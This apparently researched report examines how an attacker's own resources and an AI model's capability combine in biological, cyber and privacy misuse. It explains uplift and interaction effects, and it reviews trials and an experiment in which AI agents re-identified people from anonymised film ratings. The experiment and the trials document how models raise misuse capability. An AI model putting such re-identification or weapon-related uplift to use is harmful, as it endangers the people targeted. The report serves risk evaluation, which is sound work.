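# Side information versus model capability in AI-enabled harm

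## What counts as side information, and why does it matter?

People can misuse AI models, especially large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work towards a biological weapon, break into computer systems or uncover private facts about someone. The harm rarely comes from the model alone, because what people can do with its answers also depends on any training, files, passwords or equipment they already have. When an attack succeeds, or a test suggests that one could, researchers and AI companies therefore have to work out how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the attacker.

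Suppose two people ask the same model how to break into a hospital's network, and both get the same reply. One has tested corporate networks for a living for ten years and has a map of the hospital's systems and a working password. The other has a grudge but none of that experience or information. The tester sees which half of the reply applies to this hospital, corrects a mistake in it, and saves perhaps an afternoon. The other person can't tell which half is useful and has no password to try it with. If the model improves until it can find its own way in without a map or password, the tester saves a week instead of an afternoon, while the other person, who had no chance before, now has a real one.

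Side information is anything relevant to the attack that the attacker has or can get without the model, such as the password, the map and the ten years. Model capability is what a model can do on a task when the information it receives stays fixed. The grudge is neither, because it affects whether someone attacks but not what they are able to do.

### Four kinds of side information

| Kind | Where it sits | In biology | In a cyberattack | In an attack on privacy |
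|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and tacit knowledge | A person's head and hands | Keeping a cell culture alive | Judging which weakness is worth pursuing | Knowing which small details give a person away |
| Documents and public facts | Files, the open web, often the model's training data | Published papers and genomes | Public notices of software flaws | Staff lists, news reports |
| Data about a particular target | Private files, leaked databases, sometimes the open web | Seldom needed | A network map, source code | A person's posts, or a record with the name removed |
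| Access, materials and tools | Laboratories, accounts, storerooms | Equipment and reagents | Passwords, servers | A login to a restricted database |

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing or watching and that is hard to write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) grades attackers partly by how much of it they have, and uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of it into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Communal knowledge comes only from belonging to a group of practitioners. The division matters for AI because a model that works in text might well supply weak tacit knowledge, but could at best coach someone through somatic skills and has no obvious way to convey communal knowledge.

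Skill at using AI differs from other skills because it is useless without a model. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One expected that a person who had never used generative AI would gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning how to use it. Zhang's scale for this skill runs from typing prompts into a chatbot to altering the model itself.

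Money, time and helpers don't fit neatly into the four kinds, because an attacker mostly uses them to get those four. Zhang counts all three among six attributes of an attacker, along with technical sophistication, knowledge of the field and infrastructure. None of the six is data about the target, although Zhang's tier for restricted resources includes private source code and administrator rights. The omission matters little for a weapon meant to spread through a population, but data about the target could be the most important factor in breaking into one company's network or unmasking one anonymous writer.

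Documents and public facts are the hardest to classify. Anyone can search the open web for a published laboratory protocol. A model may also be able to restate the protocol from its training data, and many models can now search the web themselves. By the definition above, the protocol is side information in all these cases, because the attacker could have got it without the model. The model may still help the attacker learn that the protocol exists, pick it out from similar ones, and understand its steps. An expert needs little of that help, but a beginner may not know what to search for, so what an attacker "can get without the model" depends on the attacker's expertise.

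### Uplift and the people it is measured on

Uplift is the change in a person's success, speed or reach when they add a model to the tools they already have. The baseline is how the same kind of person performs with the same resources but without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists public documents, search engines and ordinary software among these resources. If the baseline left them out, the model would be credited with everything a search engine could have done.

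Organisations define "uplift" differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does, it means the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which is a change in model capability rather than in human performance. Uplift can also be zero, or negative if the model misleads its user, so the word sounds more hopeful, or more alarming, than it should.

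The baseline also changes over time. Search engines and office software now have AI built in, so a group told to use "only the internet" may be using a model without meaning to. If each new model is compared with a baseline that already includes last year's models, each step looks small while the distance from a world without AI keeps growing. Paskov and colleagues report that one researcher compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. Two laboratories that choose different baselines also won't get comparable results, because each is, in Zhang's words, "measuring a delta against a different zero".

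A novice is a person with little or no training in the relevant field, and an expert is a trained practitioner. Studies draw the line between them in different places. The weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose categories Zhang adopts, adds an intermediate group of "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of developing weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uses internet access as the point of comparison. It sets both a minimum and a maximum for what a non-expert participant may know, so its "non-experts" are not a random sample of the public.

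A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Many companies specify in their thresholds what kind of person the model would be helping, so the thresholds already include an assumption about side information.

### "The attacker's resources do most of the work"

The best-known argument on this side concerns marginal risk and comes from the debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked what additional risk such models bring compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. On this argument, a model's ability to produce dangerous information does not show that it adds risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

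Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps. The first three come before the analyst considers what the model adds. They are to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then the risk that already exists without open models, and then the existing defences. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. In cybersecurity, the paper notes, sophisticated attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before language models. In biology, it suggests that access to information might not be a major barrier, and that it may be better to intervene further downstream.

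This view treats an attack as a chain of steps, all of which have to work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes information as one part of that chain, and no harm follows until somebody has physically made and released something. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, reason the same way about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Writing the email is a small part of the operation. The rest takes infrastructure and expertise, and a criminal who lacks those gains little from a better-written email. If an attacker is missing a laboratory or a set of servers, a model that improves the other steps barely helps.

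The marginal-risk method does not always favour this answer, though. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to faked sexual images of real people and judged the added risk considerable, because users can adapt an open model to a particular person and people without expertise can then use the adapted model. Their low estimate for automated flaw-finding dates from February 2024, when they knew of no case of malicious users doing it successfully with open models. They expected such estimates to change as models and defences did. They also acknowledge that the method compares known threats with known alternatives, so it cannot account for a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

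### "The model now supplies what attackers lacked"

The strongest version of the opposing case concerns rare attackers rather than the average one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass destruction requires both ability and motive, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that a capable enough model would break this link by giving a "disturbed loner" the ability of a trained virologist. On this view, the danger depends on how many people gain the ability to attack, so a model could be very dangerous even if it added almost nothing for nearly everyone.

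Amodei rejects the objection that everything is on Google anyway, saying that it never was. Genomes are freely available, but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. The worry is also less about stored facts than about weeks of continuing help, like technical support that guides a confused customer through one fault after another, which a static public document cannot provide.

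Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that models can describe in words what makes a technical project succeed. If they are right, models can already provide part of what looked like the attacker's own contribution. Much of the disagreement about biology is over whether this is true or whether the missing skill is mostly manual, in which case the attacker still has to supply it.

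The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the same view of cyberattacks. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) observes that skill and ability were the same thing until computers separated them. First came "script kiddies", who ran attack tools that others had written, with little understanding of what they were doing. Now models can break into networks with only minimal prompting. Schneier concedes in passing that these models all work better for skilled attackers. This complicates his argument, because an unskilled person might gain a new ability while a skilled one gains more from the same model.

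Amodei concedes that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have. That would lower the number of attacks, but it would not change what the model contributes to each one.

### "Neither has a fixed share"

Some argue that the risk can't be divided into a share from the attacker and a share from the model, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height, because the value of each depends on how much there is of the other. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk depends on what the AI can do and on who uses it, with what expertise, intent, materials and safeguards. A joint analysis from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, cited by Zhang, similarly attributes the risk of AI misuse in general to the interaction of a model's capabilities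 with an actor's skills, infrastructure and surroundings.

Chan and colleagues illustrate how an actor's existing knowledge and resources affect what they gain from a model. A person with basic university biology may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask sharper questions and notice bad answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. A lone actor still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to carry out an operation using the same information. States already have expert staff and private data, so their relative gain may be small, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for an amateur.

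The key quantity is the interaction effect, the amount by which a model's uplift changes when the attacker's side information changes. People with little skill gain the most if the model replaces skill, and the least if the model depends on the user's skill. No evidence could contradict an answer of "it depends", so a useful claim has to specify the side information, the task and the direction of the effect.

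### What turns on the answer

If an attack depends mostly on the attacker's resources, defenders should focus on monitoring those resources. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. In computer security, the equivalents are passwords, network maps and unpatched machines. Insiders are harder to guard against because they already have the access that such checks protect.

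If the model supplies the missing part, the safeguards belong on the model: training it to refuse, filtering out dangerous output, and limiting who may use it. Amodei also wants DNA orders screened, but not as a substitute for guardrails on AI systems. Schneier agrees with much of this account of the problem but doubts the solution, because smaller models that run on people's own computers will circulate without guardrails. *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to an essay by Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with the opposite title, argues that some protections make sense on the model and others on the product or in the setting where people use it.

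Side information most directly affects how well restricting training data works. Leaving hazardous material out of a model's training protects only against people who cannot obtain that material and supply it themselves. If harm depends on the combination of model and side information, a developer also has to estimate which users would become dangerous with a given model, based on what they already have. The developer of a closed model can revise that estimate after release, because it can monitor how people use the model and cut off access. A developer that publishes the weights has to make the estimate once, before release, and account for everyone who might ever download them.

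## How can the model's contribution be separated from the attacker's?

To find out what a model adds for different people, a researcher needs at least four measurements. These are the success rates, with and without the model, of people who have some piece of side information, such as a password, and of people who lack it. A single result obtained with a model provides only one of the four, so it can't show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the side information.

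### The formula for uplift

Write p(m, s) for the probability that an attack succeeds, where m is the model or other tool and s is the attacker's side information. The uplift at a given s is

uplift(s) = p(with model, s) − p(without model, s)

Because s is the same in both terms, whatever the attacker could have done alone cancels out. The interaction effect is the difference between two uplifts:

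interaction = uplift(more side information) − uplift(less side information)

In the hospital network example again, with invented numbers, a model raises an attacker's chance of getting in from 1% to 5% without a password and from 60% to 70% with one. The uplifts are 4 and 10 percentage points, so the interaction is +6 points. Calculating it from the password's effect gives the same result, since the password adds 59 points without a model and 65 with one. The attacker gains those 6 points only by having both, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

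*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an experiment that measured uplift from two starting points. Non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Comparing people who had the model from the start with people who had only a search engine gives "generative" uplift, the help a model provides in making a plan from nothing. Another group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, which gives "revisionist" uplift. But nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so the revisionist figure includes any improvement people would have made with just the extra day.

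The same study found that plans written with the model were sometimes rated equal to an expert's instruction, but it confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A high score with the model, p(with model, s), is evidence of uplift only when the score without the model is clearly lower.

### Substitutes, complements and the choice of scale

The model and the side information are substitutes if uplift falls as side information grows, because each does work the other would have done. A model that explains technical terms, for example, is probably a substitute for a textbook. The model and the side information are complements if uplift rises as side information grows, because each makes the other more useful, as the model and the password do in the invented hospital numbers.

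The same tool can be a substitute for one attacker's knowledge and a complement to another's. Suppose a thief has one guess at a four-digit PIN and a tool that reveals the first two digits. If the thief knows nothing about the PIN, the tool raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the thief already knows the first two digits, the tool adds nothing, so the tool and that knowledge are substitutes. If the thief already knows the last two digits, the tool raises the chance from 1 in 100 to certainty, so the tool and that knowledge are complements. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) generalizes this by defining the value of information as how well a person does, on average, if they see the information and then make the best decision they can. Whether two pieces of information are substitutes therefore depends on the decision as well as on the information.

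The PIN example also shows that the gadget's measured contribution depends on whether it is calculated as a ratio or a difference. The gadget makes both the thief who knows nothing and the thief who knows the last two digits 100 times more likely to succeed. But the first thief's chance of success rises by about 1 percentage point, while the second's rises by 99.

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to compare risks by ratio or by difference, because the choice affects whom they should treat first. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives figures for lung cancer among people exposed to asbestos. Asbestos raises the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers, about six times, and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers, less than five times. The ratio is larger for non-smokers, but protecting 10,000 smokers from asbestos would prevent 355 cancers, compared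 with 56 for 10,000 non-smokers. The tutorial recommends using differences for decisions like this and suggests reporting both measures. It also notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Anyone claiming that AI's effect depends on the user therefore has to specify the scale as well as the direction.

In the hospital example, the model makes people without a password five times as likely to break in and people with one 17% more likely. In percentage points, however, the increase is 4 for the first group and 10 for the second. The extra harm in each group is the percentage-point increase multiplied by the number of people who try. If 1,000 people without a password try, and 10 with one, the model produces 40 extra break-ins in the first group and 1 in the second. The first group accounts for nearly all the added harm, despite its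 smaller percentage-point increase, because it is much larger.

An interaction is also harder to measure than an uplift because it compares two differences, each with its own error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names interactions in particular as results for which researchers need to check that a trial is large enough.

### A worked example: finding people by their film ratings

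An experiment on re-identification, the linking of an anonymous record to a named person, provides measured values for this calculation. Netflix had published its customers' film ratings under anonymous IDs for a public contest. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov described an algorithm that could find a person's record using a few of their ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack with AI agents.

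The experiment used three random samples of 1,000 users from the Netflix data. To represent what an attacker might know about a target, it used 2, 4, 6 or 8 of that person's ratings. Each rating had an even chance of moving by one star, and each date moved by up to 21 days. The task was to find the person's record among the 1,000. The experiment compared the 2008 algorithm, which specialists had built for this purpose, with an agent running on GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, two models from 2025. The agent had general instructions in plain English and could run code, but had no web access.

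| Ratings known | Algorithm | GPT-5 | GPT-5's uplift | Claude 4.5 | Claude 4.5's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | +23.2 | 53.3% | −2.7 |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | +4.3 | 97.3% | +6.8 |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.4% | +0.7 | 93.1% | −3.6 |
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | +0.7 | 97.3% | −1.0 |

Going from the weakest setup in the GPT-5 comparisons (2 ratings and the algorithm) to the strongest (8 ratings and GPT-5) adds 43.0 points. The share credited to the extra ratings depends on which change is made first.

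| Order of change | Credit to the data | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| More data first, then GPT-5 | 42.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 first, then more data | 19.8 | 23.2 |
| Average of the two | about 31 | about 12 |

This kind of average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is a sensible way to split a bill but a misleading description of risk, because GPT-5 did not add 12 points in any row of the table. It added 23 points when the attacker knew very little about the target (2 ratings) and less than 1 when the attacker knew a lot (8 ratings). The interaction is therefore −22.5 points, which makes GPT-5 and the data strong substitutes.

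This is partly a ceiling effect. With 8 ratings the algorithm fails only 1.7% of the time, so no model could have added more than 1.7 points. GPT-5's contribution looks more consistent when measured as the share of failures it removes, which is about half with 2 ratings (from 44.0% to 20.8%) and about two fifths with 8 (from 1.7% to 1.0%). The second figure is uncertain, though, because the 0.7-point gain is no larger than the spread of GPT-5's scores over the three samples.

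With 2 ratings, Claude 4.5 scored below the algorithm, but its score had a spread of ±19 points, so the experiment can't show which is better. Ko and colleagues examined its failures and found that it often left several plausible candidates unresolved, whereas GPT-5 more consistently broke ties using weak clues, such as how close the dates were. Given the same data and task, GPT-5 provided a large uplift, while Claude 4.5 provided no detectable uplift.

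The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of model. The 56.0% comes from a version of the algorithm that accepts dates up to 14 days apart, but the experimenters had moved dates by up to 21 days, so it rejects roughly a third of the true matches because of their dates. Accepting differences of up to 21 days raises the score to 60.2% and reduces GPT-5's uplift from 23 points to 19. Somebody who knew how noisy the data was would have chosen the better setting, and that knowledge is also side information.

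More importantly, the comparison is with a tool that experts built, and many attackers would have no tool at all. Picking a record at random succeeds once in 1,000 tries, whether the attacker knows 2 ratings or 8. Against that baseline, GPT-5 adds 79 percentage points with 2 ratings and 99 with 8. The uplift rises with the data, so the model and the data are complements by this measure. Averaging over the two orders in which the model and the extra ratings can be added credits the model with 89 of the 99 points. Random guessing is too low a baseline, because a patient person with a spreadsheet would do better, but the true figure for a novice probably lies between the estimates from the two baselines. With 8 ratings, then, GPT-5 adds almost nothing for an attacker who can run the algorithm but could account for nearly all the success of one who can't.

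### How privacy theory dealt with side information

Privacy researchers faced the same problem with statistical databases, which publish totals and averages about a population while keeping individual records private. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the goal that access to such a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. In the notation above, the database's uplift to an attacker should be zero, whatever side information the attacker has.

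Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can achieve this. In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells them little by itself, but together with the database it gives her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

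The general proof, which Dwork developed with the cryptographer Moni Naor, extends the example using encryption. A helper who can see all the records picks a secret about somebody and encrypts it, using as the key the facts that the database exists to teach its users. The attacker receives the encrypted secret as side information. On its own it looks like random noise, but anyone who has used the database knows those facts and can work out the key and read the secret. Dwork states the theorem in terms of the attacker's chance of success with the database and the side information, minus the chance with the side information alone. That difference is an uplift, and in this construction it is close to 1, the largest possible value. The database alone doesn't reveal the secret either, so the database and the side information are perfect complements.

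Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that such an attacker is "arguably contrived". They conclude that the obstacle is the database's usefulness, since the attacker would lack a key only if the database taught its users nothing.

Less contrived attackers can also exploit side information. If a firm publishes the exact average salary of its ten employees, any nine of them who compare payslips can calculate the tenth person's pay. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) uses such an attacker, who knows every record except one, to explain why Dalenius's goal fails. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) reaches a similar result for its own definition of safety. An exact average is safe against an attacker who knows only what such data tends to look like, but unsafe if the attacker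 can also have side information about the actual records.

Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry responded by asking a different question. Instead of comparing a world with the database to a world without it, differential privacy compares the database with an almost identical one that lacks a single person's record. If D₁ and D₂ are two such databases, K is the procedure that produces the published answer, and S is any set of possible answers, then K is ε-differentially private when

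Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The database's owner chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any published result at most about 11% more likely. The owner achieves this by adding random noise to each answer, in proportion to the most that one person's record could change it. One person can change a count of smokers by only 1, so a little noise is enough.

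Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, define precisely what this means. They represent side information as any set of beliefs about the database, which the attacker updates by the rules of probability after seeing the published answer. They then compare the attacker's conclusion with the one the attacker would have reached if a blank entry had replaced one person's record. Differential privacy keeps these two conclusions close together.

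*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) describes differential privacy as a limit on the causal effect of one person's record. This is a narrower promise than a limit on what an attacker can infer, and the attacker's conclusion can still be far from what they believed beforehand. For example, suppose a health insurer that knew nothing about smoking reads a study linking it to lung disease, and raises the premiums of Alice, a smoker. The study has harmed Alice's interests, but it would have done so whether or not she took part.

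Another branch of the theory, quantitative information flow, uses almost the same formula as uplift. It measures how much a system's visible output helps someone guess a secret. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) sets out the basic quantities. The prior vulnerability is how well an attacker can expect to do by making the best possible guess from initial knowledge alone. The posterior vulnerability is how well they can expect to do after seeing the output. Leakage compares the two, either as a difference or as a ratio. The PIN example applies unchanged, with the gadget as the system.

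The analyst also has to state what counts as success. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) describes a "gain function" that assigns a value to every possible guess for every possible secret. The analyst needs a different function for a thief with one attempt at a PIN than for a thief with three, and the same gadget leaks a different amount to each.

#### When an attack is only a good guess

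Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, applied the with-and-without comparison to machine learning and found that a line of research had left out the baseline without the model. The attack they studied tries to fill in a missing sensitive fact, such as a patient's ethnicity, using the rest of the record and access to a model trained on it. The model is a small neural network that leaks information, not a chatbot that the attacker asks for help. Statisticians have long filled in missing values without such a model by looking for patterns in similar records, a method called imputation. Jayaraman and Evans showed that earlier attacks revealed no more than imputation did. In three of four tests, three of the attacks were less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

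They then built a stronger attack that examines the activity of the network's individual neurons, and varied how much data the attacker had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 Texas hospital records. About 28% of patients in the data were Hispanic.

| Other records the attacker holds | Correct by imputation | Correct by examining the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
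| 5,000 | 62% | 64% | +2 |
| 500 | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| 50 | 24% | 50% | +26 |

As in the Netflix experiment, the model and the data are substitutes. When the attacker has 50 records, imputation does no better than picking patients at random, and the model supplies nearly all the useful information. With 5,000 records, the 2-point gain is smaller than the error in either figure. The earlier researchers had considered only attackers with plenty of data from the right population, for whom the model adds least. If Jayaraman and Evans had done the same, they would have concluded that the model leaked nothing important.

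Training the network with differential privacy didn't stop the attack, because the leak consisted of patterns across the patient population, and differential privacy limits only what any one patient's record contributes to them. It wouldn't have stopped Alice's insurer either, who also relied on a population-wide pattern.

### What carries over to the misuse of AI

The comparison applies fully to AI models: an evaluator measures an attacker's success with and without the model while holding side information fixed, then repeats the measurement at other levels of side information. The reason for Dwork's result applies in part. In encryption, the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but an honest analyst and an attacker using a public database see the same answers and differ only in what else they know. A publicly available AI model is similar, since an explanation of how a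 virus spreads can help both a student and someone who already has everything else an attack requires. A very useful model would therefore probably give uplift to at least some attackers with some side information.

This applies to AI only by analogy. Dwork and Naor's proof relies on side information that an all-seeing helper has built to fit the database. It doesn't show that anyone holds information that would combine as neatly with a chatbot's answers about pathogens or hospital networks. Only experiments and records of misuse can show what information of this kind real attackers have.

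The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't extend to misuse. Differential privacy works because one person's record barely affects an average, so a little noise can hide the record's effect. Misuse concerns what the whole model contributes. Training a language model with differential privacy would limit what it could reveal about any one person in its training data, but would not similarly limit what users could learn from it about chemistry or computer networks, because the model learns those subjects from a great many documents.

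These theories also assume an attacker who, unlike a real one, always makes the best possible guess. Such an attacker can ignore unhelpful information, so leakage never falls below zero. Uplift can fall below zero, because real people follow bad advice and agents make mistakes that a simpler tool would not. Differential privacy, however, covers every attacker, including those with side information that nobody has thought of, while a trial covers only the kinds of people the researchers recruited, with the materials they handed out.

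Lastly, the theories fix the attacker's side information before the attack begins, but a modern agent can search for more. In another experiment, run alongside their InferLink benchmark, Ko and colleagues gave a web-connected agent only old search histories, and it found the public evidence about the searchers on its own. That evidence counts as side information, just as a published laboratory protocol does, but an unaided person might have needed weeks to find it. A researcher can measure this part of the model's contribution only by giving people without the model the same web access and time, and seeing how much of the evidence they find.

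## Does a user's prior knowledge decide how much AI helps in biology?

A direct test would give a model to half of a group of novices and half of a group of trained biologists, then compare how much it helped each group. The trial closest to this design dates from 2024. Most later trials tested one group at a time: novices answering questions, novices in a laboratory, or biologists with doctorates writing plans. Together, the trials show that models help novices a great deal with answering questions and much less with laboratory work. Researchers still haven't settled whether trained people gain more or less than novices, and the answer probably varies with the task.

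### The first trials, in 2024

RAND and OpenAI published the first sizeable trials in early 2024. At RAND, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan imaginary biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. One model slightly raised the scores and the other slightly lowered them, but chance could explain both differences. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some only the internet and others also a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. If real, this would mean that the model helps trained people more, but chance could explain these gains too. Models have improved enormously since then. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* (2026) that its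 model Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

### Novices answering questions

The largest set of results on written work comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with models and without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one coding task each, either with models or without. Everyone could search the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were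 among the best available in mid-2025. Participants could work for up to 13 hours on the longest task.

Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Even with models, novices got most answers wrong. Many questions asked them to pick every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong.

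The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found an effect of similar size on a different kind of written task. Non-experts who used models to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect unless success was rare in both groups. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that 54% succeeded with a model, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

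#### Novices with models against experts without

For four of their eight tests, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who used the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

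However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The extra time can't explain the assisted novices' improvement, because the unassisted novices had it too, but it could explain part of the assisted novices' lead over the experts. The study can show that a model substitutes for some training on questions like these, but it can't show whether training makes a model more useful, because no experts used models.

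On most of the tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone and assisted novices scored 25.3%, so the novices were getting only about half of what the model could do. One of the exceptions was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

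#### When everyone had the key paper

In one of the eight tests, a long virology task, the models gave no measurable uplift. Every participant received a published paper before starting that described the method the task relied on. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing out the paper probably shrank the uplift, because participants no longer had to find the right literature, only read it.

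If this explanation is right, the paper alone provided the help that the model would have given. AI gave no measurable benefit to people who already had the paper, but it might have helped others a lot. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study doesn't test this directly, and it had only 15 participants. The explanation does fit the unassisted novices' unusually high score, since they averaged about 5% across all the tests.

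### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of how much models help people do the work. Active Site, the researchers' organisation, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

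The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Both groups took safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, and received no other training. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

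The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, and four of the 77 with models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
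| Measuring an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at this task with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference.

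#### What the trial could and couldn't detect

The result, 5.2% with models against 6.6% in the internet group, is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from about 7% to 12%. The 95% interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

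The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helps (with a probability of 85.5%), and an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance.

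The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, where people had to produce two pieces with no errors. The models may have helped weaker participants get further into the task before they failed. Whether these people would have succeeded with more time matters a lot for security, since a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

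#### The test of prior experience

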